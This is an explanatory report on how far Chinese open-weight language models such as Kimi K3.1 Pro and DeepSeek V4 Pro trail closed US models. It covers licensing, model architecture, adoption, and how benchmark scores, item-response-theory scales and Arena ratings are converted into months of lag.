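# Chinese open-weight AI models compared with the US frontier: capability gap, cost and data security

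## The Chinese models and their closed US rivals

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The best-known ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all from American companies. These companies keep their leading models on computers that they control or license, and customers pay to send in requests and receive answers. Most of their Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and the e-commerce group Alibaba, let anyone download many of their models. These four usually charge less than the American companies for the versions they run themselves. Several large American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, now run Chinese models in their daily business.

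Supporters of this practice cite the price, while critics cite Chinese law, possible tampering and the drawbacks of depending on a supplier in a rival country. The two sides often argue about different things because they use "open", "Chinese" and "cheap" interchangeably.

### What a downloader gets

During training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and stores what it learns as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes them as the learned values that determine how a model processes information. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

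Someone who has the weights can run the model on any suitable machine and keep that exact version for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data to produce a derived model. They cannot rebuild the model from scratch or find out what it was trained on, because the developer keeps the training data and usually the training code.

For this reason "open-weight" is a more accurate label than the common "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with that definition, and none includes the data recipe. Some models are fully open, and Mozilla mentions a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data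 and code. Most of the Chinese models in Luong's survey are only open-weight.

The licence matters too. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, but added the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Its successors use Moonshot's own licences. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) notes that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In practice, a developer can tighten the terms only for future versions, because companies that already have the files can keep using them.

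### Tokens, experts and size

Language models process and generate text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Providers charge per million tokens.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and most of the models discussed here have both a total count and a smaller count of parameters used on each token. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time of its release, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion on any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their results. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 1.8%. The active share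 of all parameters is higher, at 3.7%, because some parts of the network process every token.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, and so how fast and cheap the model is to run. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes. Willison puts the K3 download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Moonshot has therefore compressed the weights heavily, but they are still far too large for any home computer.

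### Three ways to use the same model

Most people use a Chinese model through its first-party service, the app or API run by the developer. Moonshot, for example, offers its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through a chat site, a coding tool and an API, all of which send what the user types to Moonshot.

A third-party host is a company that downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access. Several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price and speed, and a customer can pick one in a country whose laws suit them. The announcement of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions work with such hosts before the weights were public. The developer of a closed model decides who else, if anyone, may run it.

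The remaining option is self-hosting, on hardware that the user owns or rents. Starting the software is easy. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives one command to install a free program that runs models and another to launch the model. The hardware and upkeep are harder. In a developer survey published by Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap that Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. The most common complaint, from 27% of respondents, was high infrastructure or computing costs. Many self-hosters settle for a smaller, less capable model. Mozilla found that the best open model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the firm Artificial Analysis. The best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top.

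People reading about risk can easily confuse these routes. A finding about where DeepSeek's app stores conversations does not apply to a company running DeepSeek's weights on its own server. But anything the developer trained into the weights is present whichever route the company uses.

### Releases since DeepSeek-R1

The current wave began in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Luong writes that it showed Chinese laboratories could approach the frontier, the level of the best available models, despite US export controls on advanced chips. R1 also led more open models to use large mixture-of-experts designs and to reason through intermediate steps before answering.

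Chinese labs released models faster in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 later in the year. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) dates the release of its weights to 27 July. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on the service on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November (5 November in China, where TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release). K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by training K3 further with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

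Both models were closed in practice for eleven or twelve days after launch, when much of the publicity about their being "open" appeared. For a company that will only use weights on its own servers, the relevant date is when the weights were released.

As of early December 2026, the leading closed American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Published comparisons often use older models. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, so a claim that K3.1 Pro "beats GPT-6" may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

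### Open, Chinese and cheap

The table sorts some of these models by where they come from and whether their weights are public.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
| American or European | Amazon Ergo, OpenAI GPT-OSS, Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

Some Chinese models are closed and some Western ones are open, although most public debate compares open Chinese models with closed US ones. Alibaba publishes more open weights than any other Chinese company, but it offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service. Amazon released the open-weight Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models (The Rundown AI, December 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). The French company Mistral published the weights of its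 trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A buyer who wants to run a model privately therefore does not have to choose a Chinese one, but may have to accept a weaker one.

Prices don't match either distinction neatly. Moonshot charges half the per-token price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but about the same as Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a phone maker that also publishes models, charge less than Moonshot.

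### Who uses the Chinese models

The longest record of use comes from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of new derived models uploaded in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

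These totals are limited evidence of how widely the largest flagship models are used. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or 82%, and its lead comes from small models. About three quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The count includes every request for a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate it, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers counts once. The ranking can look quite different within a single size class. Six months after its release, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its class at the same age. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached the tenth-place mark in its own class. The totals do show that Qwen has become the default base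 for small custom models.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, gives a better view of the large ones because it counts the tokens that models process. By Mozilla's count, eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But the data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a marketplace for comparing models probably attracts customers who care about price.

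Scientists have moved in the same direction, but more slowly and very unevenly. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched about 21 million research articles for signs that researchers had used a language model in their research, rather than just mentioned one or used it to polish the text. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family and 22.0% used Qwen. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight use, or roughly 27% of these papers. Much of this use is by Chinese researchers. After adjusting for other factors, the share using Chinese open-weight models was 37.1% among papers with a Chinese institution behind them and 9.2% among papers with no visible link to China.

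No comparable count exists for American companies, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The House committees examined three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It could drop most of them almost immediately but expects that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, would take six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot.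 The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Chinese developers' sales figures will therefore miss much of this use, and the Cursor case suggests that some customers do not know they are using Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash's technology chief had praised a Moonshot model as better and cheaper, and that the startup Lindy had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models.

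Airbnb chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to its chief executive, Brian Chesky, quoted in an April 2026 letter from the House Homeland Security Committee. A company in Airbnb's position also has to judge how far the model trails the best closed one on the work it needs done. The gap may be large for scientific research and very small for summarising a support call. The company has to work out what each correctly finished piece of work costs, including failed attempts and hardware, because a model with a low price per token may not be cheaper overall. It also has to weigh the risks of sending customers' data to the service it has chosen, or of building on weights whose training it cannot inspect.

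## How to measure the gap in points and in months

To conclude that Chinese models are "eight months behind," an evaluator chooses a set of tests, puts all the models on one scale, and converts the difference in scores into time. Evaluators who make different choices at these steps can reach very different estimates for the same model.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 with test results that put it about two months behind the best American models. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation that put it about eight months behind. CAISI explained its method in enough detail for a reader to follow each step.

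### Choosing the tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the share of tasks solved by V4 Pro and two American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
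| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

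V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks: the three mathematics contests, the two sets of science questions and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard hacking challenges. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench and has not published its tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen.

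DeepSeek's technical report includes none of those three. On the benchmarks DeepSeek did report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. On CAISI's full suite, it performs like GPT-5, released in August 2025. So the choice of tests accounts for most of the difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month gap.

The omission does not necessarily mean DeepSeek hid bad results. It could not have run PortBench, for example, because only CAISI has the tasks. But a developer can choose which results to publish after seeing them, whereas CAISI committed to its suite beforehand.

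### Putting all the models on one scale

Averaging is the simplest way to combine nine scores, but it treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 94% to 99%, even though the second eliminates five sixths of a model's errors. Averaging also fails when some models were not run on every test, which is normal when an evaluator compares models released over several years.

CAISI instead used an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. Suppose that students sat different exam papers with some questions in common. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, an examiner can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI treats models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions. It used the simplest version of the method, which has one formula:

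p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the formula gives 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, and two units above gives 88%. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

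The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (δ). Adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero.

For the fit, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. The three mathematics contests together therefore count as much as the single cybersecurity benchmark.

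CAISI reports each model's ability in points, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points.

V4 Pro is therefore 460 points behind GPT-5.5. Since 460 is 2.3 times 200, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9, so V4 Pro's odds are 9/12.5, or 0.72. V4 Pro would solve that task about 42% of the time (0.72/1.72), and Opus 4.6 about 68%.

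How much this gap matters depends on how hard the work is. The formula predicts that V4 Pro will succeed 89% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but only 7% of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. A company with easy tasks might therefore hardly notice a gap that makes the model useless to a company with hard ones.

The factor of 12.5 applies to single tasks, not to whole benchmarks. A benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which brings their overall scores closer together. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's.

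### Converting points into time

Few people have a feel for how large a 460-point gap is, so evaluators usually convert it into months. The common measure is the look-back lag, which is how far back one has to go to find a frontier model that was no better than today's best open-weight model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the software developer yaroslavvb (2026) defines it as gap = D − T, where D is the release date of the newer model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one.

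For V4 Pro, D is 24 April 2026. If V4 Pro matches GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, the look-back lag is 260 days, or about eight and a half months. If it matches GPT-5.4, as DeepSeek's own results suggest, the lag is 50 days. If it matches Opus 4.6, the lag is 78 days. CAISI also used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to draw trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models over time, and found that the American line tends to run about eight months ahead.

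These dates also show that statistical noise explains little of the disagreement. If GPT-5 stood at roughly 800 points, the frontier rose by 460 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress at that rate, whereas changing the tests moved the estimate by six months.

Forward lag is the time that open-weight models will need to reach today's frontier, and nobody can measure it until they get there. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, uses two models to explain how forward lag differs from look-back lag. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Those 130 days were the forward lag in September 2024, when the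 figure was still unknown, and the look-back lag in January 2025, when anyone could calculate it.

Anyone deciding whether to wait for an open model as good as today's best closed one needs the forward lag. The look-back lag estimates it reasonably well only if both sides keep their pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. When the frontier speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger capability gap, and open developers who keep their old pace will take longer to catch up than the look-back lag implies. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Moonshot's July model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag had shrunk in months, "but the months are denser now".

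### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely has its own political agenda. CAISI took steps that partly address this concern. It fixed the suite in advance, ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI picked tests for their results or accidentally lowered the model's scores, but the suite could still have favored American models from the start.

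The Decoder also disputes the trend. It reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and points out that the gap in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has stayed roughly constant. CAISI writes only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because if the frontier is accelerating, a constant eight-month lead will still grow in points.

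A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on a few tests. CAISI weighted each domain equally, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, each the only benchmark in its domain, each make up a fifth of the nine-benchmark suite. PortBench makes up another tenth. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly therefore carry half the weight. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, those three would have carried a third, and V4 Pro would probably have come out closer to the frontier. CAISI also tested V4 Pro on only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the IRT model to estimate the full score of 32%.

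A good reply is that the other six benchmarks can no longer distinguish the leading models. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on measuring AI capability, explains that a test whose questions are all of similar difficulty is sensitive only to models near that level. If two models both score 96% on a mathematics contest, one may still be much better at mathematics, but the contest is too easy to show it. A real gap should therefore show up mainly on hard tests. This explains the contest scores well, but it is less convincing for FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and PhD-level science problems on which GPT-5.5 scored only 79% and V4 Pro 74%, ahead of Opus 4.6. V4 Pro seems to be much closer to the frontier in science than in hacking, and a statistical model that gives each system a single ability score cannot represent this difference.

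Some of CAISI's scores also differ from published ones. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, while the benchmark's organisers scored it at about 69%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 79% and 85%. CAISI says it averages over tasks differently from the organisers. Both American models lost about six points, so the difference gives no sign of a bias against V4 Pro, but CAISI's scores aren't comparable with official ones. The same applies to SWE-Bench Verified, where CAISI's results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, surrounding software and token limits differ.

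The last objection is that IRT was made for exams with thousands of students, while CAISI had only 35 AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) compared four common ways of fitting IRT models, using benchmark results simulated under 18,000 different conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities were bunched together or otherwise unevenly spread. The paper did not test CAISI's own calculation, which uses only one number per model and one per task, and this limits what can go wrong. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is far too wide for the two to have changed places by accident. But V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the cheaper American model that CAISI used for its cost comparison, are only 51 points apart and their margins of error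 overlap, so those two could be in the wrong order. Averaging scores instead would not avoid the problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al. (2026), writing for CAISI's parent agency, find that explicit statistical models account for the uncertainty in benchmark results better than simpler methods do.

Even with these objections, the eight-month figure is still valid as a rough summary of the gap on CAISI's suite. A team that wants a model for hacking tests or large programming jobs can expect a gap of about that size, but may find almost no gap in contest-style mathematics.

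### What the other scales measure

CAISI evaluates only a few models a year, so for most new releases readers will instead see a figure from Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or Arena. A "point" means something different on each.

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, describes the aim as comparing models across a wide range of abilities and dates even when they never took the same tests. It does this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The method resembles CAISI's, but works on whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

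σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, in the same way as the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end says little about how good the model is.

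Because tests differ in slope, the same gap in ECI points produces different score gaps on different tests. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. Epoch AI describes an eight-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a gap of that size, if the weaker model scores 50%, the formula predicts about 84% for the stronger one on ARC-AGI and about 65% on WeirdML. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly 460 points apart on CAISI's scale, so readers need to know which scale is used to interpret a gap in points.

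Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index much more simply, as a weighted average of test results. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1. Four categories each carry 25% of the weight: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that covers factual knowledge and hard exam questions. The most heavily weighted tests, at 15% each, include a set of simulated business projects and a set of changes to real software that a project's maintainers would have to be willing to accept. One index point is roughly one percentage point of the weighted average. For example, a terminal-based coding test counts for 10%, so a model that solves ten percentage points more of its tasks gains one point overall.

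This average is easy to understand and suits a buyer whose work resembles the mix of tests. It is poorly suited to comparisons over time, because Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points in July 2026, and in August its index ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63. On version 4.3.2, in use by October, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* shows 44 for Kimi K3 and 51 for Claude Opus 5. Both scores fell by about a dozen points because the tests had changed. For this reason, Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who lists index scores in an online gallery of models, keeps the results from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields.

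Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* page describes the index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. Scores run into the hundreds. As with the ECI, old and new models can share a scale without having taken all the same tests, but the scores mean nothing on their own.

Arena rates models by people's votes rather than by tasks with right answers. Visitors to its website enter a request, see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins a vote, and equal ratings mean an even chance. The ratings are a good guide to which answers people like, but voters may miss subtle mistakes, and two models of very different ability can answer an easy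 request equally well.

Votes and tests gave different results when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its place above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparison of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. In the same week, Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind both models on its broader index. Both results can be correct, since voters preferred K3's web pages but the index covers a mixture of business, science and coding tasks.

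### Why a "2.7% gap" has no meaning

The most quoted figure for the gap between the two countries is 2.7%, which comes from Arena ratings. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives this figure and concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, and the difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

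The division is correct, but the resulting percentage is meaningless because Arena's scale, like CAISI's, has no natural zero. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, these two would have 503 and 464 and the "gap" would be 8.4%; if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%. Neither change would alter any votes. Saying that a 20°C day is twice as warm as a 10°C day is the same mistake, because the ratio changes when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

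The difference is best expressed as a share of votes. Thirty-nine points correspond to odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model wins about 56% of the votes between the two. This is a small lead, so Stanford's conclusion is reasonable as a description of what voters prefer. For comparison, *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 had 1,449 points in Arena's coding comparison earlier in the year, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,567. Opus 4.6's score was only 8% higher, but by the same formula it would win about 66% of the votes.

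Even the 56% figure doesn't measure how many months the Chinese model is behind, or how often it fails at tasks the American model completes. Two models can get nearly equal votes but score very differently on CAISI's hacking challenges.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its several lags

The most recent estimate for the strongest Chinese open-weight model comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), which uses the Progress Index and the look-back method. For each important open-weight release, Raschka took the date the weights became public and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score.

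Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which by Raschka's count came out 93 days before 3 December, or about 1 September. The length of the lag depends on the end date used.

| Counting to | Date in 2026 | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on Moonshot's own service | 23 October | 52 |
| Release of the weights | 4 November | 64 |
| Publication of Raschka's analysis | 3 December | 93 |

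Customers of Moonshot's own service waited 52 days for an equivalent of Fable 5.1, and self-hosters waited 64. The 93 days measure how long ago any model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. That number grows by one every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. Someone can therefore make the gap look small by quoting the lag on release day, or large by quoting it just before the next release.

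Raschka's other results range from 71 to 175 days. Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from Meta, was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 exactly 95 days earlier, on 23 April, and Artificial Analysis had also judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in the analysis, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December. By this measure, a buyer who insists on an open model from the United States gives up about three months relative to K3.1 Pro.

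The look-back method compares K3.1 Pro with the newest closed level it reached, so K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag also does not show how long open-weight models took to catch up with older closed models. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on about 9 June and that it scored below 337, since Fable 5.1 was the first to reach that level. An open-weight model had therefore passed Fable 5 by the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days later. Unless another open-weight model reached Fable 5's level sooner, the forward lag for Fable 5 was almost five months.

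*How far behind are open models* counts every gap that a new release closes. The paper sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open model does. One release can close several gaps at once, some of which may have been open for a long time. In the paper's data, Kimi K2.5 closed one gap of about ten months, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind. This method tends to give a longer lag than Raschka's for the same release.

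Both methods date each level from the first closed model that reached it, and that model often got slightly lucky on the test. *How far behind are open models* notes that this can favour closed models, because many benchmarks test more of them and so give them more chances of an early lucky score. Closed models also come out at uneven intervals, every few weeks, so a small change in an open model's score can match it with a different closed model and move the lag by a month or more. Because Raschka counts only models that the public could use, his lag measures the distance between products, and the laboratories may have had equally good models in private for some time.

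On 3 December the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. The forward lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach 368, is still unknown.

Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro had looked closer to the top when it launched. On 23 October Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, which placed it fourth among 215 entries. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed only one model ahead of it, Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. K3.1 Pro probably ranked fourth in the index rather than second because Artificial Analysis lists some models several times, once for each level of reasoning effort.

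So the same model was three points from the lead in October and three months behind in December. This is partly because Fable 5.2 now leads and partly because of the choice of index. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of Fable 5.1, and its look-back lag would run from the launch of Opus 5.5, the only closed model on Willison's list that scored higher. On the Progress Index, it only matched Fable 5.1. A rank also doesn't show how far behind a model is in time. Only a handful of companies release models at this level, so a model can be about seven weeks behind and still have very few competitors above it.

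## How far behind the models are on each kind of task

The lag varies so much between kinds of task that any single figure for it is misleading. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking for programming web pages when it launched in July 2026. On one of the hardest mathematics tests, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Epoch AI has published the longest series of estimates, which its *Open-weight models* lists by date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later did the same for Epoch AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), recalculated the lag from published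 scores for Kimi K3, and Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) did so for open-weight models as a group.

| Evaluator | Date | Models compared | Kind of task | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | General | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Nine tests in five domains | 8 |
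| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | General | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Dborin | About June 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Intelligence Index, mostly agent work and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 |
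| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | General (Epoch's index) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | General (Progress Index) | 2 when the weights came out |

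All of these are look-back lags.

### General capability

In its most recent general estimate, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap on Epoch's index, the ECI, was eight points. To calculate the lag in months, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on each day and found the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better.

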